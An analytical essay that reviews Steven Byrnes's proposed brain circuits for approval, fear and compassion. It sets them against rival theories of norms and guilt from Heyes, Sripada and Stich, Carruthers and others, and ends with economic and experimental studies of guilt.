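In the essays of 2023 and 2024, Byrnes proposed a dedicated drive for admiration. He used the word valence for how good or bad a thought seems, and said that you "like / admire" someone if the thought of them has positive valence. In this sense a king can admire his loyal adviser. In outline, the rule was:

reward = k × V

V is how good you imagine you seem to the other person, and it is negative if they seem to dislike you. The multiplier k grows with your admiration for them. If you admire Hanks and barely notice the teenager, the same compliment is much more rewarding from Hanks.

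The reader pointed out that the innate parts of the brain would have no way to recognize such a thought. When another commenter asked about this, Byrnes suggested that imagining Zoe's approval is two thoughts in quick succession. You think about Zoe, and then you imagine her thinking about you, which moves your spatial attention from her to your own body. A small group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem could detect this shift and multiply how good Zoe seems to you by how good you seem to her.

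Byrnes said at the time that he was not at all confident in this, and he later abandoned it, leaving him with no proposed circuit for the drive.

### What happens when someone looks at you

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains the wish for approval without a dedicated circuit. The compassion circuit already gives you a reward when a friend seems pleased. Byrnes argues that it can produce a wish for approval without evidence that the friend is pleased with you in particular, because the circuit responds most strongly when the friend is already thinking about you.

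Eye contact is his main example. Suppose Zoe looks up from her desk as you walk in:

| | In Zoe's brain | In your brain |
|---|---|---|
| She turns to you | Her orienting reflex points her eyes at you | An innate detector registers that someone is looking at you |
| Your eyes meet | Her conspecific flag is on, and she is thinking about you | Your conspecific flag is on, your arousal jumps, and you are thinking about her |
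| She reacts | She feels pleased or displeased, often because of you | Your readout picks up her feeling |
| You learn | | If she is a friend, you get reward for her pleasure or punishment for her displeasure |

The same process happens in Zoe's brain, since you are now looking at her. Each of you gets the reward while the other is paying attention to you, so you each learn to want the other's approval without your brain having to work out whom the other's feeling is about. Short-term predictors then extend the response, and eventually you can enjoy Zoe's approval while alone at home.

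Other signals work the same way. A person in sunglasses who turns to face you is probably thinking about you, and so is someone who walks up and says "hey". Byrnes expects that brains have long had detectors for this kind of attention, because a mouse that sees a fox turn towards it should stop hiding and run. He believes the human brainstem has a detector for eye contact, but the face-sensitive neurons researchers have found in monkey midbrains don't show that it does.

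The circuit can make mistakes. If Zoe meets your eye while she is still angry with her landlord, it punishes you for anger that has nothing to do with you. This may not matter much, because people's feelings during eye contact concern each other often enough for the brain to learn the general pattern.

Mockery is a bigger problem for the theory. A friend who laughs at you is feeling pleasure while looking at you and thinking about you, so the circuit should reward you. To explain why mockery hurts, Byrnes would have to say that the laugh briefly turns the friend into an enemy, or that you sense contempt underneath the amusement and register it as displeasure. Praise can also fail to please. People are often wary of praise that contradicts how they see themselves, and people with a low opinion of themselves may recoil from it. Perhaps the praise seems insincere to them, or raises their arousal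 so much that it becomes unpleasant. The theory allows all of these explanations but doesn't specify when each one applies.

### Whose approval matters

In Byrnes's new circuit, how much you want someone's approval depends on your arousal, and so on how much seems to be at stake. He had previously thought that it depended on how much you admire them. You may like your boss only mildly and still be very pleased when she praises you. The friend–enemy parameter still matters, so you wouldn't react the same way to an enemy's praise.

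He thinks this fits everyday life better. His nine-year-old son desperately wants to impress his parents, but didn't care at all about impressing a four-year-old who idolized him. This example fits both versions, though, because a boy's parents are important to him and he probably admires them too.

The building permit example separates the versions better. If admiration sets the strength of the reward, praise from Hanks should please you more than praise from the official. If the stakes set it, the official should have an advantage, since he can affect your life and Hanks can't. Yet Byrnes could still explain a preference for Hanks. He says that some people raise your arousal by seeming larger than life, and that admiring someone raises the stakes because it gives them the power to crush your self-esteem. So a fair test would have to measure arousal directly, perhaps through pupil size,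 and check whether it predicts pleasure better than admiration does.

The new version does have one clear advantage in explaining why people tend to take a devoted admirer for granted. The earlier version needed a separate mechanism to reduce the reward as people got used to being admired. In the new version, someone who will admire you whatever you do gradually stops seeming important to deal with, so your arousal falls and the reward falls with it.

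Byrnes has since withdrawn most of the earlier account. In June 2026 he added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* saying "you probably shouldn't bother reading this post at all" and directing readers to his later essays. One reason is that he had confused two kinds of valence. The brain learns to estimate how good a thing is, but an actual reward signal can override the estimate. He now thinks that the thought of another person almost always comes with such a signal, so the learned estimate can't explain what it is to admire someone. He expects that valence helps to set the friend–enemy parameter, but says he still doesn't understand the details. He has also withdrawn his explanation of self-esteem and part of his account of why people copy those they admire.

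In May 2026, Byrnes wrote that he was more confident than ever that the drive is innate, though he now prefers the name Approval Reward because the drive does more than make people want admiration. For example, if you bring Zoe good news, you enjoy her happiness as you tell her, even if you aren't thinking that she will like you more afterwards. He considers this a small difference, since people would behave much the same in either case.

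His confidence in the drive has therefore outlasted several explanations of how it works. This is reasonable if the evidence from behavior is good, because people knew hunger was innate long before anyone found its neurons. But it also means the eye-contact circuit isn't what convinced him, so finding a fault in it probably wouldn't change his mind about the drive.

### Prestige, dominance and fear

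People can also get their way by frightening others. In 2001, Henrich and Gil-White distinguished two routes to high status, prestige and dominance. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes dominance as the pursuit of rank through actual or threatened aggression and coercion. It contrasts this with theories in which status depends on how much value others see in a person.

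Byrnes distinguishes dominance from prestige by asking why one person lets another take the lead. Suppose Alice and Beth are choosing a restaurant. If Beth gives way because she is afraid of offending Alice, Alice has dominance. If Beth admires Alice so much that she assumes any restaurant Alice likes must be wonderful, Alice has prestige. He regards these as caricatures, and some cases fit neither, such as an employee who flatters the boss to get a promotion.

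He proposes that Approval Reward makes people seek prestige for its own sake, and that a separate drive to be feared makes them seek dominance. He doesn't think people have an innate drive to lead, but leading is still useful because the leader gets to make decisions for the group, such as where to eat.

An animal that others fear can get food and mates without having to fight. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng explains this with a standard model in which two animals want the same thing and each can fight for it or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the aggressor takes everything without being hurt. If both fight, they risk injury. When animals can switch between the two strategies, natural selection can favor any rule that determines which strategy each uses, even an arbitrary one such as "whoever arrives first fights", because such rules prevent harmful fights. The model explains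 why animals benefit when others give way to them, but they could get this benefit without finding it rewarding in itself to be feared.

The circuit that Byrnes proposes is similar to the one for compassion:

reward = C × A × S

C is the conspecific flag and A is your own arousal, as before. S is how frightened or submissive the other person seems. Eye contact would again make the response stronger, so people would mostly learn to enjoy being feared themselves. Byrnes isn't sure whether S is closer to fear or to submission, as when a rat rolls onto its back. He guesses that one signal in the Steering Subsystem produces both.

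He points out one way this circuit misfires. Suppose a bully is threatening you and your friend, and your friend gives in. The circuit detects your friend's submission and rewards you for it, although you aren't dominating anyone. He suggests that the circuit might switch off whenever you are afraid or submissive yourself.

That wouldn't solve every case. A child who is terrified of a harmless dog may look a parent in the eye for help. If the parent isn't afraid, the circuit should reward the parent for the child's fear. Sympathy Reward would also make that fear unpleasant for the parent, and in most parents the displeasure presumably outweighs the pleasure. But a parent who enjoyed being feared more than most parents do should then feel at least some pleasure at the child's panic, and it isn't obvious that such parents do.

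Convergent learning is also a stronger alternative explanation for the wish to be feared than for the wish to be admired. A bully whom other children fear quickly gets ordinary rewards, such as their lunch money and the best seat on the bus. Byrnes's reasons for thinking that the wish to be admired is innate don't automatically apply to the wish to be feared, and he says he mostly hasn't thought much about that drive.

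### Autism, psychopathy and narcissism

In Byrnes's everyday experience, compassion and the wish for approval seem to vary fairly independently from person to person, though they should go together if one circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what makes the circuit fire. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who reacts to eye contact but barely reacts when she glimpses someone or overhears a distant conversation. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval much more than she learns to care how others feel in general.

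He predicts from this that people with generally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. He says he hasn't checked this and that it isn't a strong prediction.

It also requires more than the multiplication in his circuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a glimpse of someone normally raises arousal to 0.2 and eye contact raises it to 0.8. If Phoebe's arousal is half as strong, hers rises to 0.1 and 0.4, so eye contact still has four times the effect of a glimpse. That ratio changes only if weak signals have no effect. With a cutoff at 0.15, Phoebe's circuit would respond to eye contact but not to a glimpse.

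In Byrnes's account, autism shows the opposite pattern. He thinks many autistic people have an easily triggered arousal system, so they react strongly even to a glimpse of someone. They find eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid it. Their circuit then fires mostly when nobody is attending to them, which would give them fairly typical compassion but an especially weak wish for admiration.

Some evidence supports parts of this. Many autistic people dislike eye contact, which gave John Elder Robison the title of his memoir, *Look Me in the Eye*. An autistic reader also pointed Byrnes to research, including a meta-analysis, that suggests autistic people feel more distress than average when others suffer. But a purely learned wish for approval could produce the same pattern, because a child who avoids eye contact has fewer chances to learn what approval brings. Byrnes's explanation also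 fits poorly with his suspicion that autistic people often lack the innate signals of a social setting. That suspicion led him to revise his theory of laughter.

The same reader said she had almost no concern for others' feelings but a very strong wish to be liked, the reverse of what Byrnes predicted. He suggested that she might have feelings of concern and not notice them, or might have learned long ago to avoid sympathy because it was so painful. A single case can't refute a claim about what is common. His suggestions may be right, but they would explain almost any combination of traits.

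He has a simpler explanation for psychopathy, which he usually calls sociopathy. He thinks its root cause is low physiological arousal. If arousal multiplies social rewards but not hunger, a psychopath will have an ordinary appetite but very little Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward. This is consistent with the example of Phoebe if a psychopath's arousal is so low that even eye contact has little effect.

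Byrnes finds support in the psychologist Martha Stout, who listened for almost 25 years to patients whom sociopaths had harmed. She concluded that the best sign that someone is a sociopath is an appeal for pity. People who pity you feel unhappy as they think about you, so Approval Reward should make most people reluctant to seek pity, even when it would get them favors. Someone without Approval Reward can use pity freely. But Stout relied on victims' accounts, and the victims may have noticed the appeals for pity only because of what happened later. The reader who favored learning also suggested that many psychopaths had traumatic childhoods and might have learned different strategies as a result.

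Many psychopaths still seem to want power over others. Byrnes attributes this to the drive to be feared, which he thinks may be strong in some of them. But in his proposed circuit, the strength of that drive is also multiplied by arousal, so psychopaths' low arousal should weaken it too. He could remove arousal from the circuit, or accept that psychopaths seek power mainly for what it gets them.

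Byrnes suggests that people with narcissistic personality disorder have an unusually strong jump in arousal when someone gives them attention, which would exaggerate the effects of praise and criticism. This fits the standard diagnostic manual's description of them as very sensitive to criticism and defeat. Byrnes also cites a finding that patients score about the same as other people on a common narcissism questionnaire, which he takes to mean that the disorder isn't mainly about thinking highly of oneself. The autistic reader replied that the questionnaire measures grandiosity, and that one designed to detect insecure narcissism might well separate the two groups.

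Byrnes adds that if the jump in arousal is too strong, a person may start avoiding attention and develop autism instead. The same cause could then produce either a craving for attention or an aversion to it, so researchers would have to measure people's arousal to predict which. He calls these ideas low-confidence guesses and says that most of what he knows about narcissistic personality disorder comes from a few blog posts, videos and podcasts.

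## Norms, pride and the part played by culture

Some groups of friends admire honesty, while others admire ruthlessness or skill on a skateboard. People have to learn what counts as admirable from those around them. According to Byrnes, Approval Reward responds only to how people who matter to you seem to feel about you, and contains no information about what is admirable. He thinks this is why one innate drive can support almost any custom.

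### Two teenagers

Byrnes compares two cultures, one that admires walking alone outdoors and one that admires reading. Maya and Leo, hypothetical teenagers from the first and second culture, have the same innate drives, and both enjoy walking and reading in bed. Maya adores her older cousins, who spend every weekend in the hills and find it embarrassing to stay in with a book. Leo's idols are studious and find solitary walks a bit sad.

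When Maya describes a long walk, her cousins are delighted with her and she gets Approval Reward. When Leo describes one, his friends wince and he gets a small punishment. After enough of these moments, walking seems admirable to Maya and faintly shameful to Leo. They have learned about reading in the same way, but there it is Leo who finds it admirable and Maya who finds it faintly shameful. They follow opposite customs because the same drive has rewarded them for different things.

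The drive doesn't make people copy whatever is common. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds tend to find 17-year-olds impressive and copy them, while they ignore the norms of 40-year-olds or break them on purpose. He thinks self-described rebels are almost always following norms too, perhaps ones taken from film characters or from the idea that being authentic is admirable. This may be true of many rebels, but it is hard to test, because somebody, real or fictional, would approve of almost anything a rebel does.

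If people enjoy an activity partly because others enjoy it, they can end up caring deeply about something almost arbitrary. So Approval Reward might explain why a school has strict norms about jeans, but it can't predict which style of jeans those norms will favor.

### Pride as imagined approval

On the hill, Maya can imagine her cousins watching her, and her short-term predictors respond as they would if her cousins were really watching, but more weakly. This gives her a small reward immediately, before she sees them. Byrnes thinks this reward is often what people call pride.

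He suspects that most people seek it constantly. He wouldn't be surprised if some thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him once complimented one of his blog posts, he felt a strong urge to reread the post and wondered why. He decided that he was imagining this person reading and liking each paragraph.

The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and the urge to reread could have a simpler cause, such as curiosity about what the reader had liked. If the imagined audience is often too faint to notice, people can't confirm by introspection that it is there. A better test would be to observe someone whose idols change. If Maya came to admire Leo's friends, she should start to lose her pride in walking before any of them had mentioned it to her.

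### Which desires feel like your own

Leo still likes walking, but when he walks instead of studying, he says his restlessness got the better of him. After an evening in bed with a novel, Maya says her legs were sore and she is addicted to a silly book. Each treats the admired desire as really their own and the other as an urge that happened to them. Byrnes adds that this division predicts what people want to want, what they use willpower for, and what they would change about themselves with drugs or therapy.

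He explains it in two steps:

1. Some thoughts are about yourself. The sensation of pain in your knee is not one of them, but picturing yourself with an injured knee is, especially as someone else would see you. Because such thoughts are closely associated with how you look to others, they tend to feel good when what you are doing is admired.
2. A desire feels like your own if it still seems good when you think about yourself acting on it.

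Walking is pleasant for Leo, but the picture of himself walking alone is not.

Some evolutionary psychologists explain the same pattern by a special instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes considers implausible as neuroscience. Sociologists, as he reads them, attribute it to wishful thinking, in which people find reasons to believe they have the admirable traits they want. Byrnes used to accept this second explanation, but in his newer account, Leo's thought of himself studying already feels better than his thought of himself walking, so he doesn't have to talk himself into anything.

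If this is right, people with very little Approval Reward should have a weaker sense of which desires are theirs. In May 2026 Byrnes noted that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a strong, stable sense of self. This fits the prediction but is only weak support for it, because sociopaths differ from other people in many other ways.

### Who mocked the first pair of skinny jeans?

People also enforce norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* counts gossip, criticism, disapproving body language and violence as enforcement. Byrnes at first explained enforcement the same way as pride. For example, if your idols wear baggy jeans and you mock a stranger's skinny ones, you can imagine your idols enjoying it.

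A reader objected that this works only where people already punish what they dislike. Your idols will take your mockery as a sign that you love baggy jeans only if they have seen people mock what they disapprove of. Before anyone did this, nobody would have had a reason to expect approval for it. Approval could keep the practice going, but something else had to start it. Sympathy for the victim could have started the punishment of harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain mockery over jeans, which hurt nobody.

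Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, notes a similar gap in a theory based on an instinct to imitate others. Such an instinct could easily explain why people comply with norms, but it is less clear how it could explain why they punish those who don't.

Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. The first step doesn't depend on norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Every time Beth argues for sushi, Alice's evening is likely to get worse. This pushes Beth from "friend" towards "enemy" in Alice's brain, so Alice becomes angry and wants to make Beth suffer for it.

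In the second step, everyone has seen many such quarrels and has learned that people get angry at those who do things they consider bad. Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry at Ella for wearing skinny ones, Doris will infer that Carol loves baggy jeans too. Carol expects this, so she finds the idea of getting angry at Ella rewarding. She may then work up real anger or just act angry.

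The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how the friend–enemy parameter changes, which he admits he hasn't worked out. The explanation also requires Carol to predict what Doris will infer. A teenager can do this easily, but children seem to start correcting others long before they can.

### Six views of what is innate

Byrnes's account doesn't require innate machinery specifically for norms. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued that humans do have such machinery. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that general learning and culture can explain norms without it. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who criticized Panksepp's emotional systems, would say much the same about the emotions involved. Another proposal, from research on cultural evolution, is that people pass on norms mainly through approval, but it supposes that they learn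 to value approval. Carruthers proposes both an innate norm system and a fast way of absorbing a culture's values.

| View | What is innate | What people learn | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Approval Reward and other social drives | Whom to admire, and every norm | Approval stops being pleasant once it no longer brings anything else |
| Sripada and Stich | A system for detecting, storing, obeying and enforcing norms | What the norms are | A few ordinary rewards can reverse what young children enforce |
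| Heyes | General learning, attention to faces and voices, sensitivity to social rewards | Norms, the idea of a norm, and emotions such as guilt | Children reason about norms before they could have learned to |
| Barrett | Good and bad feeling, and arousal | Concepts such as pride and shame, which turn feelings into emotions | A dedicated circuit produces pride in people who have no such concept |
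| Learned approval | General learning from rewards | The value of approval, and then norms | Babies enjoy approval before it could have come to predict food or comfort |
| Carruthers | A norm system, and a strong influence of beliefs on feelings | The values of the group | This influence turns out to be a by-product of general intelligence |

### Is there a system just for norms?

Sripada and Stich proposed a system with two parts. The first detects signs of a local norm, infers the rule and passes it to the second, which stores it, makes people want to follow it for its own sake, detects violations and makes people want to punish them. They argued that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal and appear early in childhood without teaching. People also follow norms when they have nothing to gain, such as when tipping at a restaurant they will never visit again.

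Heyes thinks that norms do not require a dedicated system, because every society could have arrived at them through convergent learning. An ability can be important without having its own evolved mechanism. Reading, for example, was invented too recently for evolution to have built one.

She also argues that a system designed for rules about what is right should keep those rules separate from facts about what is common, but people mix the two. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, making comments such as "that's not allowed". In another, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a stagnar. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended both on how long stagnars usually were and on how well each length worked.

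This is a problem for Sripada and Stich's account, but it doesn't refute it. Carruthers accepts an innate norm system and treats the confusion as a useful shortcut, because what most people do usually works. Heyes replies that a bias towards copying the majority affects all social learning, so anyone who appeals to it gives up part of the claim that norms have their own mechanisms.

Her evidence on punishment also bears on Byrnes's theory. In economic games, people will pay to punish a player who cheated somebody else, even when all the players are anonymous, but the experimenter is always watching. In experiments outside such games, people in Western populations seldom pay to punish on a stranger's behalf when no one can see them. Byrnes's theory predicts something like this, because Carol has Doris in mind when she gets angry at Ella. The theory still allows for some private punishment,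 since Carol can imagine Doris even when alone.

### Children who correct a puppet

In experiments on "normative protest", a child watches an adult use an object one way and then a puppet use it differently. Three-year-olds, and in some studies 18-month-olds, often object with "No!" or "Must go in there!". Proponents of an innate norm system can say that the child has inferred a rule and is enforcing it.

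Heyes points out that the child has seen the action only once, from one person, and has no evidence that anyone else approves of it. She suggests two simpler causes. People and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so the puppet's action feels slightly bad. Copying adults has also earned the child smiles before, and the puppet is spoiling the chance of another. The child has learned that words like "No!" and "must" make people stop.

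To test this, she proposes rewarding some children before the experiment for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If ordinary learning is responsible, these children should protest when the puppet copies the adult. If they have an innate norm system, the training should make little difference. The explanation remains a hypothesis until someone runs this test.

Her first cause would also help Byrnes explain how people first came to object to Ella's jeans. The jeans harm nobody, so a quarrel over dinner is a poor model for that objection. But if unfamiliar clothes are slightly unpleasant to look at, people might see Ella as slightly more of an enemy even without a conflict of interest. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also find some new things delightful, including new fashions.

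### Where do the feelings come from?

Monsó and Moore (2023) write in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* that compliance, in Heyes's theory, consists of acting in ways likely to win approval and avoid disapproval. This is very close to Byrnes's view. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who stood up whenever an adult entered the room. At first they did it for attention and smiles, but after many repetitions standing up became a habit and felt pleasant in itself.

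She disagrees with Byrnes more about emotions. In her view, people start with feelings that are only good or bad and more or less intense, and learned ideas about what others expect turn these into guilt, shame or indignation. Under Barrett's similar theory, when Maya feels warm and slightly excited on the hill, she feels proud because her culture has given her the concept of pride.

Byrnes can accept much of this. The main disagreement is over why Maya enjoys her cousins' delight. Kelly suggests that a theory like Barrett's might add a tendency to copy other people's feelings. If Maya copies her cousins' pleasure while they are looking at her, the effect is much like that of Approval Reward.

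Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, argues that Heyes leaves out something important. He imagines talking to a colleague who is about to lose their job and doesn't know it. Staying silent would be much easier, and he keeps telling himself to do so, but a pressure builds until he feels he has to tell them. Telling them will bring him no reward and make the conversation less predictable, so neither ordinary reward learning nor a liking for the familiar seems to explain the pressure.

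In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2023) concedes that she said far too little about feelings, but she doubts that the pressure people feel to follow norms is specific to norms. She reports feeling a general sense of conflict, like when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket.

Byrnes's drives suggest another answer. It is unpleasant to imagine the colleague reading the formal letter, and worse to imagine their anger when they learn that you knew. But it is also unpleasant to imagine telling them, so the theory would have to explain why the later scene outweighs the immediate one.

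### Could people learn to value approval?

One proposal is that people learn to value approval. Babies can learn to connect a parent's mood with what follows, such as food or shouting. Approval could then become valuable in itself, much as standing up did for the Victorian children.

Approval and disapproval also let people learn without suffering the consequences of a mistake. A scolded child can learn to avoid a poisonous mushroom without eating it, and a novice farmer can learn from others' disapproval that his technique is bad before the harvest fails. Approval can also sustain a practice whose benefits nobody sees. Some farmers in Kalimantan, on Borneo, use bird omens to choose where to sow. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich conjectures that this works because it makes their choices random, when their own judgment would lead them to plant too often in recently flooded places. The farmers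 don't need to know this to keep following the omens if their neighbors approve of those who do.

Byrnes's tofu and feta argument implies that a learned liking for approval should eventually fade. But Carruthers describes research on animals that suggests the fading may be less complete. When an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward, it seems to learn that the signal is worthless here and now. If the signal is paired with the reward once more, its old value can return immediately. So a child who still gets an occasional hug along with praise might go on valuing praise for a long time.

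Carruthers thinks values can also spread without any reward at first. Placebos relieve pain because people expect them to, and people enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. He proposes that beliefs evolved to have an unusually strong influence on feelings in humans, which lets people absorb their group's values quickly. Approval and disapproval then strengthen those values. On this view, Maya could stop enjoying a book after hearing her cousins call reading embarrassing, even if no one had yet winced at her.

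In one study Carruthers cites, children who were told that "Squarefaces" were good and "Thinfaces" bad took on those attitudes, but children who saw a group paired with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. This is a problem for any theory in which rewards must teach each new liking, including Byrnes's, which requires a reward signal to follow within about a second. Byrnes could reply that the words triggered the children's predictors, or that the children wanted to agree with the adult. To test his own idea, Carruthers suggests checking whether more intelligent people respond more strongly to placebos. If they did, the effect might just be a by-product of general intelligence, but he knows of no evidence for this.

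### Evidence from cultures, children and twins

Every culture studied has norms, but their content varies widely. Cultures also differ in how strict they are. India and Japan have many strict norms and tolerate little deviance, while the Netherlands and Ukraine are looser. All six views can explain both the shared tendency to have norms and the local variety.

Differences in timing are a little more informative. Heyes reports that at about age three, children in China start to favor people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany start at about five. She takes this as evidence of cultural learning. But an innate system might also develop sooner in children who get more practice.

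Early development is also weak evidence that norm-following is innate, because children have many chances to learn norms. Adults reveal what they approve of in casual remarks, and toddlers practice sharing in play. As evidence for learning, Heyes cites a finding that children use more modal verbs, which include "must" and "should", if their parents do. But parents also pass on their genes, so this finding alone can't show that the children learned the habit.

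Twin studies try to separate genetic influences from environmental ones. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some trait, genes probably contribute to it. Researchers use these comparisons to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Byrnes relies on this research to explain why adults in the same culture have different personalities. He favors differences in the strength of their innate drives as an explanation, and gives less weight to how their parents raised them. He assumes the same is true of narrow traits such as concern for others, but he hasn't yet analyzed data on them.

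Experience can matter even when a trait is highly heritable. Byrnes suggests that some people are born prone to social trauma, and that a particular humiliation in childhood then affects them for decades. In another family, something else would probably have hurt them. The humiliation is a real cause, but a twin study would attribute much of the result to genes. Identical twins also differ, partly through luck. Byrnes's wife became noticeably happier in the year after she left a job she hated, and an identical twin who still had a bad job would probably have answered a personality questionnaire differently.

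A twin study showing that sensitivity to approval is highly heritable would not settle whether people value approval innately or learn to value it. Byrnes would say that the same drive has different settings in different people. Heyes already accepts that people inherit a sensitivity to social rewards, and someone who thinks that people learn to value approval could say that some children inherit a capacity to learn this faster.

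Heritability also depends on who is in the study. If every twin in Maya's town grows up admiring people who walk in the hills, differences in culture can't explain why some of them walk more than others. The study might then find walking highly heritable, even though the town's admiration for it is the main reason they all walk.

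## Guilt

Suppose you are looking after a friend's apartment and you break her grandmother's bowl. You tell her the cat did it, and she believes you. You may still feel guilty months later, even if you are sure that nobody will find out. This suggests that guilt is more than a fear of what others will think.

A reader of *Social drives 1* told Byrnes that private guilt looked like a penalty for breaking a norm, which wouldn't require anyone else's attention. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can explain private guilt.

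### Feeling found out when nobody knows

He argues that you can be certain nobody will ever find out and still react a little as if somebody might. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. You know the spider can't get out, but that doesn't immediately calm you. The situation with the broken bowl resembles earlier occasions when people caught you and were upset. Your short-term predictors learned from those occasions, so the thought of the bowl triggers a weaker version of the same unpleasant reaction.

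Byrnes claims only that this makes people somewhat less willing to break norms in secret, at least in the short term. He allows that the effect might be very small, so it may not explain guilt that keeps someone awake for weeks. The effect should also fade if someone repeatedly breaks the same norm without getting caught, because their predictors should learn that nothing bad follows. But the predictors learn only under certain conditions, so Byrnes could still explain guilt that took years to fade.

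The autistic reader who had a very strong wish to be liked is a difficult case for Byrnes. She said she had essentially no capacity for guilt, even after deliberately doing things that distressed people she loved. If guilt comes from Approval Reward, she should feel a lot of it. Byrnes suggested that she feels guilt but doesn't notice it, since she has trouble identifying her emotions. She partly agreed, and recalled an unpleasant pressure in her head when she thought about one of the worst things she had done. But she doubted this was the whole explanation, because she notices her other strong emotions.

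### Disapproval, sympathy or a broken rule

Sympathy Reward is another possible source of private guilt in Byrnes's theory, though he doesn't mention it in his reply. It makes imagining your friend sweeping up the pieces unpleasant, whoever she blames.

The reader suggested that breaking a norm is unpleasant in itself. The norm system Kelly describes would fit this well. Its processes seem fast and automatic, which could explain why guilt depends so little on your chances of getting caught.

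Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) defend a related view, which they trace to Adam Smith. They think that besides caring about their reputation, people feel a "sense of should", an obligation to do what others expect even when they aren't hoping for any reward. Someone who cared only about their reputation would want to appear to follow norms but wouldn't mind breaking them in secret. The sense of should also differs from a simple penalty for breaking norms because it can depend on what one particular person expects of you.

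In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Fear of disapproval | Sympathy for the victim | Penalty for breaking a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find out | Weak guilt that may fade | Guilt whenever you think of the victim | Full guilt |
| The same act does more harm | More guilt if people would blame you more | More guilt | The same guilt |
| You break a rule but hurt nobody | Guilt if people would disapprove | No guilt | Guilt |
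| Someone else did the harm | No guilt | The same distress | No guilt |

Sympathy can't fully explain guilt. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) includes failures of self-control among the causes of guilt, and someone who secretly abandons a diet has no victim to feel sorry for. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* adds that people usually feel guilty about particular actions for which they take responsibility. If the cat really had broken the bowl, your friend's loss would be just as sad, but you wouldn't feel guilty.

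### The price of letting someone down

Economists have a model of guilt that doesn't require them to choose between these explanations. They call it guilt aversion, and it assumes that people dislike giving others less than they expected. They often study it with a trust game, in which player A decides whether to trust player B, who can then cooperate or keep more of the money. A simple version of the model gives B's utility, or how good an outcome is for B, as:

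U = b − θ × max(0, E − a)

- b is the money B receives.
- a is the money A receives.
- E is the amount A expected to receive.
- θ (theta) is how much B minds disappointing A.
- max(0, E − a) is the amount by which A's payment falls short of what A expected. It is 0 if A gets at least that much.

*Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences in Guilt* gives an example of a game between two players, A and B, with payments in yen. A can choose "Out", which ends the game with a fixed payment to each player, or "In", which lets B choose whether to cooperate or defect. A also estimates how likely B is to cooperate, and B sees this estimate before choosing. In the example, A chooses "In" and estimates an 80 percent chance that B will cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 780 yen and B gets 650. If B defects, A gets 220 and B gets 910.

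1. A expects 0.8 × 780 + 0.2 × 220 = 668 yen on average.
2. If B cooperates, A gets more than this, so B feels no guilt. B's utility is 650.
3. If B defects, A gets 448 yen less than expected. B's utility is 910 − 448θ.
4. B does better by cooperating if 910 − 448θ is less than 650, which means that θ must be above about 0.58.

If A had put the probability at only 40 percent, A would expect 444 yen, and defecting would leave A 224 yen short of that. B would then cooperate only if θ were above about 1.16. So if B's θ is 0.8, B will cooperate with the trusting player but defect against the suspicious one, even though defecting costs either player 560 yen.

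A fixed penalty for betraying people wouldn't produce this difference, but B could be following a more specific norm, such as not letting down people who rely on you. Sympathy and fear of disapproval can also explain it, since a trusting player is likely to be more hurt and annoyed.

If A gets 220 yen, A knows that B defected, so the game can't separate B's fear of disapproval from B's sympathy for A. A better version would sometimes override B's choice at random, so that A couldn't tell whether B or chance was to blame. Fear of disapproval should then affect B less, but sympathy should matter as much as before whenever B's choice wasn't overridden.

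*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019) linked psychopathic traits to weaker guilt aversion. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that psychopaths have low arousal, which would weaken both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Because both would be weakened, the finding can't show which one normally produces guilt. A theory based on a norm penalty would need the added assumption that psychopathy weakens that penalty.

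### Guilt and shame after a painful mistake

Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which is more about how your actions affected others, from shame, which is more about what kind of person you are. According to one evolutionary theory, guilt makes people repair harm to those they value, while shame protects them from being valued less by others. If so, guilt should depend more on how badly the victim was hurt, and shame more on how clearly you were to blame.

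*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) tested this with about forty participants, who each lay in a brain scanner and played a game with three other people. All four estimated the number of dots on a screen, and if any of them got it wrong, someone else supposedly received a painful electric shock. The victim didn't exist, and the other players were working with the researchers, who had fixed the results in advance.

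The shock had four levels of strength. A participant who made a mistake could be the only one to blame or share the blame with one, two or three others. After each mistake, participants chose how much money to give the victim. After the game, they rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt about the different outcomes.

The researchers estimated how steeply each feeling rose with harm and with responsibility:

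| | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| More harm | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| More responsibility | 0.57 | 0.93 |

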